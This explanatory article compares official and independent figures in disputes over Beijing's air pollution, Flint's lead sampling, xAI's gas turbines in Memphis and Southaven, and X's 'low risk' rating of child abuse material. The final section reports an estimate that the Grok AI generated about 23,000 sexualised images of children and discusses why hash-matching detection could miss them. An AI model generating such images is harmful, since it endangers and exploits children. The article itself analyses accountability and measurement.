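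A second statistical test used Benford's law, which describes how often each digit comes first in many kinds of natural data, including air pollution readings:

share of readings that begin with digit *d* = log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*)

About 30% of readings should begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. People who invent or adjust numbers tend to disturb this pattern. Beijing's official readings fitted it poorly until the end of 2012 and closely from 2013 on, while the fit of the embassy's readings did not change. Misreporting in Beijing therefore probably ended around 2012, when the measurement system changed. The test can't show which days' readings were false or who altered them.

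The most direct evidence came from the city's own stations. In October 2012 Beijing was publishing PM2.5 readings on a trial basis. Dialogue Earth's *Official air pollution data in Beijing still failing the public* reported that the station nearest the embassy often showed less PM10 than PM2.5, which is physically impossible because PM10 includes all PM2.5. During a severe episode that month, the station's new PM2.5 average was only 1% below the embassy's. Because the two matched so closely, instrument error or an odd location is unlikely to explain the old gap, and the PM10 figures are suspect. The article's writer had made the original accusations in 2008, but the comparison used published readings that anyone could check.

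China added PM2.5 to its national air standard in 2012, and in January 2013 began publishing real-time readings from 74 cities. Dialogue Earth partly credits public pressure created by the embassy's feed. Several Chinese cities were already measuring PM2.5 in 2009 and the government was considering a standard, so the feed was not the only reason. David Vance Wagner, a former adviser to the Chinese government, told the Los Angeles Times that revising the old standard was politically hard after ten years of announcing improvements. Adding a pollutant let officials start a new series without correcting the old one.

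Later cheating was easier to detect because official and independent monitors reported in the same unit. Turiel and Kaufmann (2021), in *Evidence of air quality data misreporting in China*, compared hourly PM2.5 readings from local stations and American diplomatic monitors in five Chinese cities between January 2015 and June 2017. They looked for hours when the two sets of readings temporarily diverged, so a constant difference due to location would not count. In four of the cities, they found evidence that local governments had under-reported pollution, particularly when the air was bad. They say this does not refute other findings that China's air has improved.

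American monitors may also have reduced pollution. In a 2022 study of embassies around the world, Akshaya Jha and Andrea La Nauze used satellite data and estimated that PM2.5 fell by 2 to 4 micrograms per cubic metre in cities where an embassy began publishing readings. Embassies may have installed monitors where pollution was already becoming a political issue, and this is hard to rule out, but a city's reporting can't influence satellite measurements. In March 2025 the US State Department stopped sharing its embassies' air data, citing its budget. Beijing's residents had official PM2.5 readings by then, but outsiders could no longer repeat Turiel and Kaufmann's comparison on new data.

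### Two missing samples in Flint

Flint, Michigan, began taking its drinking water from the Flint River in April 2014. The city did not add a corrosion inhibitor, a chemical that helps keep lead in old pipes from dissolving. Federal rules required the city to test tap water in high-risk homes and to act if more than a tenth of the samples had lead levels above 15 parts per billion (ppb).

For the first half of 2015, the city collected 71 samples, eight of which were above the limit. State officials then had two of the eight removed from the calculation. One, at 104 ppb, came from the home of LeeAnne Walters, whose children had become ill. The other was 20 ppb.

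| | All samples | After the exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Number of samples | 71 | 69 |
| Samples above 15 ppb | 8 (11.3%) | 6 (8.7%) |
| 90th percentile | 18 ppb | 11 ppb |
| Over the limit? | Yes | No |

Officials brought Flint under the lead limit by excluding two high readings, without having to falsify any. They had a formal reason for each exclusion: Walters had a water filter, and the other address was not an eligible home. But a filter normally lowers lead, so it is a poor reason to discard a high result. Officials were less strict about the samples they kept. The city had certified that these came from homes with lead service lines, though its records could not support that. It had also told residents to run their taps the night before sampling, which flushes out some of the lead. A consistent review would have applied the same eligibility tests to low and high readings.

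Walters contacted Marc Edwards, an engineer at Virginia Tech. In August 2015 his team and local volunteers distributed 300 sampling kits, and residents had returned 252 by early September. The 90th percentile for lead was 25 ppb. A spokesman for the state's environment department dismissed the result, saying the team found lead everywhere it went, like a magician pulling a rabbit out of a hat.

This objection is about selection, since people worried about their water are more likely to ask for a kit. But the official sample was supposed to consist of the homes most at risk, so it should have shown more lead than the independent sample from across the city, and it showed less than half as much.

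Mona Hanna-Attisha, a paediatrician at a Flint hospital, and her colleagues then compared blood lead tests on children under five from January to September 2013 with tests from the same months of 2015. They used the same months because blood lead normally rises in summer. The share of children with at least 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood rose from 2.4% to 4.9%, or from about 18 children to 36. In the neighbourhoods with the most lead in the water, it rose from 4.0% to 10.6%. Outside the city, where the water supply was different, there was no significant change.

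The state had records of far more blood tests than the hospital did, and at first it said they showed no such rise. One problem was that many homes with a Flint postcode lie outside the city and never received its water, so counting by postcode diluted the effect. Hanna-Attisha's team had mapped each child's address instead.

She announced her findings on 24 September 2015, and on 1 October the state confirmed the rise from its own data. Flint returned to Detroit's water supply on 16 October. That month the head of the environment department admitted that his staff had applied the wrong rules on corrosion control, and he resigned in December. In 2018, Gómez and colleagues published a study of 11 years of blood tests. It found that the rise had interrupted a long decline, and that Flint's children had more lead in their blood in 2006 than during the rise. These findings help in judging how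 large the harm was, but the official water figure was still wrong.

### Gas turbines in Memphis

The Memphis dispute began over the number of gas turbines at Colossus, a data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI built there in 2024 to train Grok. xAI needed power faster than the grid could supply it, so it brought in turbines on trailers, and in January 2025 it applied for a permit to run 15. In April, the Southern Environmental Law Center, a non-profit law group that opposes the project, arranged a flight over the site and photographed 35. Its *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI* gives a timeline.

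Mayor Paul Young, who said he had been in contact with xAI, replied that "there are only 15 that are on" and that the others were in storage. His count was compatible with the photographs, which showed how many turbines were on the site but not how many were running. The law group then flew over with a thermal camera, which showed 33 turbines giving off significant heat, according to The Guardian's *Elon Musk’s xAI accused of pollution over Memphis supercomputer* (2025). xAI, the mayor and the county health department did not respond to the newspaper's requests for comment.

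A thermal image covers one moment, and metal stays warm for a while after a machine stops. The images therefore can't prove that the mayor's figure was wrong on the day he gave it, though they make it hard to believe. The Greater Memphis Chamber later announced on xAI's behalf, in *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025), that "about half of the operating turbines" would keep running. This also suggests that the mayor's figure was too low, because half of 15 would be seven or eight, while half of 33 is close to the 15 turbines for which the company wanted a permit. The company's fuel records would show which figure was right.

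The health department held that temporary turbines needed no permit. According to Fortune (2025), a company representative told a public meeting that xAI wanted to "strengthen the fabric of the community" and expected the data centre to bring in more than $100 million a year in tax revenue. In June a second group, Oilfield Witness, published footage of emissions from the site (DeSmog, *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows*, 2025).

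The county approved the permit for 15 turbines on 2 July 2025. The Tri-State Defender, a Memphis newspaper, reports that the permit covers turbines with catalytic equipment to cut nitrogen oxides, and that the department said xAI had met all federal, state and local rules. Two weeks earlier, the NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, had given xAI notice that it would sue. The Southern Environmental Law Center says that xAI then removed every unpermitted turbine. The notice may only have hastened the removals, since the Chamber had already announced removals in May. No official corrected the count of 15, which became accurate because xAI removed turbines. A county board later dismissed an appeal against the permit as moot.

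None of this established what residents were breathing. The law group's timeline cites a study of satellite data that found 3% more nitrogen dioxide after xAI arrived, but a rise that small could have had other causes. The city commissioned air tests in June 2025 and reported no dangerous levels of the pollutants tested. The tests did not cover ozone, which forms when nitrogen oxides react in sunlight.

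### The same argument in Mississippi

By then xAI was planning a second data centre, Colossus 2, with its power plant across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Mississippi's regulator told the company in July 2025 that turbines on trailers would not need air permits if each stayed for 12 months or less.

In a January 2026 rule on gas turbines, the EPA warned that exempting portable ones "could leave these engines subject to no emission standards at all". Nearly two weeks later, journalists flew a thermal drone over Southaven for Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* and found 27 turbines without permits, 15 of them running. The Mississippi regulator did not dispute the count, so the disagreement was about a legal definition, which drone footage could not settle. The regulator replied that the turbines were mobile under state law and that the EPA's rule had not changed this.

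The regulator approved 41 permanent turbines in March 2026, and the NAACP sued in April over the temporary ones. On 30 July the regulator and an xAI subsidiary signed the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026), which lists every temporary turbine and the date it arrived, so the earlier figures can be checked against it.

| Date | Figure at the time | Turbines on site according to the order |
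|---|---|---|
| Late January 2026 | 27, from Floodlight's drone | 27 |
| 14 April 2026 | "At least 27", from the NAACP's complaint | 37 |
| June 2026 | 57, from court filings | 60 by 10 June |
| 30 July 2026 | 69, from the order itself | 69 |

The drone count was accurate, but the complaint's count was ten turbines too low by the time the NAACP filed it, because the company had been adding machines behind a screened fence and outsiders saw them only when somebody flew over. Gaffney (2026) writes in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* that 69 was more than double the number the company had previously acknowledged. Unusually, the official figure was higher than the independent one, because the regulator could demand a full inventory, though the official figure still relied on the operator's data. The figure of 57 comes from Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with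 Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026).

The inventory also helps to explain a dispute over pollution controls. In March, the NAACP (2026) accused the regulator of wrongly claiming that all the existing turbines had them. The order lists a control for every turbine. For 14 it is a catalyst that removes nitrogen oxides from the exhaust, and for the other 55 it is an injection of purified water, which cools the flame and generally removes less. At the time, 13 of the 27 existing turbines had only water injection, so whether all of them had controls depends on whether water injection counts as one.

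The order requires xAI to test emissions from only the 14 turbines with catalysts. One reason to choose them is that 13 may stay beyond 12 months, but they are also the cleanest on the site. Their results can't be applied to the other 55, just as the remaining samples in Flint couldn't represent the ones officials threw out.

Claims about the pollution differ mainly because they describe different things. Earthjustice, a law group that represents the NAACP, says in *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) that the plant can emit more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The company told SuperTalk, a Mississippi radio network, that "current monitoring shows local air quality meets or exceeds EPA standards." Earthjustice's figure is for what the turbines could emit, while the company's statement is about the surrounding air, so both could be true. To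 connect them, someone would have to measure the exhaust of both kinds of turbine, multiply by the hours each one ran, and place monitors downwind.

xAI asked the court to dismiss the NAACP's case. It argued that it had relied on the state's exemption, that states have primary responsibility for air quality, and that it is unconstitutional for private citizens to enforce the Clean Air Act. The July order supported the company, stating that the turbines had not broken Mississippi's permit rules. The US Justice Department also asked the court to end the case, arguing that closing the power plant would threaten AI innovation and national security. The judge, Debra Brown, refused the department's request on 19 October. Moltzen (2026), in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, reports that the department has since filed a claim against the NAACP, seeking a declaration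 that it has the power to end the suit.

On 30 October Brown rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss the lawsuit. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that she accepted that the regulator had "fairly notified" the company of its view, but held that the regulator's view did not bind the court and that the turbines were not exempt as mobile sources. The ruling lets the case continue but does not yet impose a penalty or order a shutdown. The company had switched off 11 turbines by late August and must retire the rest by mid-July 2027 under the July order.

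### Why some official figures changed

Flint's officials conceded within weeks, while Beijing took about four years to publish PM2.5 readings. One reason is that everybody in Flint already used the same unit. Virginia Tech reported the 90th percentile for lead in parts per billion, so residents could compare it with the official number and the legal limit. In Beijing, until the city published PM2.5 readings, officials could attribute any gap between the independent and official figures to particle size. A shared unit was not enough in Southaven, where both sides could count the turbines but disagreed over how they should be classified under the law.

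A second source helped most when it provided a different kind of evidence. Blood tests could be wrong for many reasons, but they did not depend on how Virginia Tech chose homes for its water samples. The two studies were not completely separate, because Hanna-Attisha used the water results to identify the worst neighbourhoods, but she did not need them to show the citywide rise in blood lead levels. The state could also check her claim against its own records. The second group's footage in Memphis helped less because it confirmed that the turbines were polluting but did not settle the dispute about permits.

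Repeated publication mattered in Beijing because officials could not dismiss thousands of hourly readings as one bad day, and because the readings made the public familiar with the problem. Flint changed course after one round of water tests and one blood study, so a long series isn't always necessary. A series is probably more useful where the harm varies from day to day or the operator keeps adding turbines.

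In all three places, the outcome also depended on someone who had the power to act and had not produced the disputed figure. China's central government had reason to distrust the local officials who sent it false readings. Michigan's health department, which resisted the blood results at first but later confirmed them, was not responsible for the water tests. In the Southaven case, a federal judge could reject a state regulator's interpretation without admitting a mistake of her own. Laws like Louisiana's prevent regulators from filling this role by barring them from acting on community air data.

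Three well-known cases can't show how often outsiders succeed. People remember Flint because the outsiders were right and officials eventually admitted it. Disputes are less likely to become famous when the independent figure was wrong, or when it was right but people in power ignored it.

### Grok and X's "low risk" rating

Most of the possible causes of disagreement also apply to a dispute over AI, in which X rated child sexual abuse material a "low risk item" and the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok had generated 23,000 sexualised images of children. The two findings may therefore be less opposed than they look.

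The most obvious difference between the figures is coverage. X's rating left out Grok and predated the image-editing feature, while the Center's estimate left out everything users uploaded themselves.

The definitions also differ. X never put a number on "low". The Center's count includes images of children in swimwear or underwear, but many countries have a narrower legal definition of child abuse material. Some of the 23,000 images may fall outside that definition and could still seriously harm the child shown.

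Detection may be a further problem. Platforms commonly look for abuse images by comparing files with a database of known ones. That works for old pictures in circulation, but it can't match a picture that Grok has just made. If X's rating relied mainly on such matches, X could have reported it honestly even though its tools couldn't detect Grok's new images. The Center's model may have missed images too.

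There is no public evidence that X falsified the rating. Outsiders couldn't show it if it had, because a rating without a number can't bunch below a limit or contradict another reading. Four sets of records would settle most of the dispute:

1. A log of every image Grok posted on X during those weeks, including deleted ones, with the time of posting, the number of views and the time of any removal.
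2. A random sample from that log, labelled under both the legal definition and the Center's. About 77,000 images would be enough to estimate a share of 0.5% to within a tenth of its value. Only reviewers with legal authority to view abuse material could do the labelling.
3. The number of child abuse images that X found each month before and after the editing feature, separated into matches with known images and new ones.
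4. The threshold X used for "low", and any internal warnings about the feature before its launch.

If the labelled sample contained about 23,000 images under the Center's definition but only 2,000 under the legal one, the difference in definitions would explain most of the gap. If it contained 23,000 under both, the rating was badly out of date by January 2026, even if it was reasonable when X wrote it. The monthly counts would show whether it had been reasonable before that. Internal warnings would bear on whether X knew. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to assess a new feature before launch if it is likely to have a critical effect on these risks, so X may also have to explain why it published no assessment of this one.

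X and its critics still lack a shared unit and a regular series of figures. The European Commission, which is investigating X, can demand all four sets of records. It could then require X to report every month, under a fixed definition, the number of such images per million posted. Outsiders could check those figures against their own samples of public posts.
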